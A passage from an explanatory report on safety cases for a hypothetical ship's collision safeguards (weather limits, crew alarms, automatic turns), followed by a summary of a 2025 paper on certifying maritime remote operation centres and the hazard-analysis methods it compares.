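| Weather limit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alarm and crew | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Automatic turn | 1.5 | 5.5 | 100 |

The first column of results is too optimistic because the crew and the computer turn the ship with the same thrusters. When the crew's turn fails for lack of thrust, the computer's turn will fail too. Of the 15 collisions that remain after the alarm, about 4.5 result from a lack of thrust, and the automatic turn can prevent only nine in ten of the others. Under the leadership group's simple rule, the two safeguards could not both receive full credit.

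None of the three designs meets the target, so the owner needs a stricter weather limit. With a free heading, the limit must reduce emergencies from 1,000 to 18 per 100,000 jobs, and the alarm and automatic turn bring the collisions down to one. With a locked heading, the limit has to reduce them to one by itself. The safety case for the ship with a free heading would then make four claims:

1. The wind threatens to saturate the thrusters on no more than 18 jobs in 100,000. This rests on the weather limit, and the evidence is a long record of forecasts compared with the wind that followed.
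2. The alarm and an operator at the console prevent 85 percent of the collisions that would follow. This rests on the four links and the trials behind them.
3. If the crew have not begun the right turn by the last safe moment, the ship turns itself. This rests on tests of the fallback, with no credit for cases in which the thrusters can't turn the ship at all.
4. The crew stop work if a thruster fails, the operator leaves the console, the heading is no longer free, or the wind could rise faster than 1 m/s per minute. This keeps the ship within the conditions that the evidence covers.

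Only the second claim depends on alarm timing. If the heading is locked, the second and third claims no longer apply, and the owner has to rely on the weather limit to address the collision risk. The alarm could still support a separate claim about clearing people from the deck.

The first claim is the hardest to support. A weather limit excludes the storms that forecasters predict, so sudden squalls, which give the crew the least time, will make up a larger share of the remaining emergencies. If the owner tightens the limit without checking for this shift, the 85 percent in the second claim may no longer hold.

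### Certifying a remote operation centre

When the operator works ashore, part of the evidence concerns the control room. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared database of hazards for such centres. Analysts would study one pairing of ship and centre, record its hazards, causes and remedies in general terms, and reuse those records when certifying the next pairing. The paper's example is a ship that enters a harbour under automatic control and may need an operator ashore to take over before it docks.

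The database would sort hazards by source:

- data communication between ship and shore, such as a disturbed channel with no backup
- the operator's displays and controls, such as a broken screen
- the operator, who may misread the data or lack practice with the joystick
- functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a warning based on outdated data

The last group is easy to overlook because nothing has to break. It would include an alarm that always sounds at 80 percent thrust, when it is too late to turn the hypothetical ship.

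Neurohr and colleagues also compared 15 methods of analysing hazards. Most of those designed for human error do not cover the technical equipment, while several technical methods need extensions to cover the operator. They suggest either combining one of each kind or using a method that can cover all four sources, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis. That method treats safety as a control problem and looks for commands that would be dangerous to give at the wrong time or to omit, so it suits the analysis of late takeovers. The comparison is a preliminary expert judgement of which sources each method covers, and it does not rate how well the method covers them. The team has not yet analysed a real centre, so the database is empty. The proposal also sets no takeover time for a centre to meet.

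It seems reasonable to reuse evidence about the alarm display or the operators' training across ships. Evidence about timing is less reusable, because timing depends on the ship and the weather as much as on the centre. If 95 percent of a centre's operators can take over one ship within two minutes, that result could support a claim for another ship with a lead time of at least two minutes. It would not support a claim for the invented ship, whose alarm leaves 90 seconds, and it can't show that either ship has enough thrust to complete the turn. The owner would have to establish the lead time and the effect of the action separately for each ship, at the loads it will meet.
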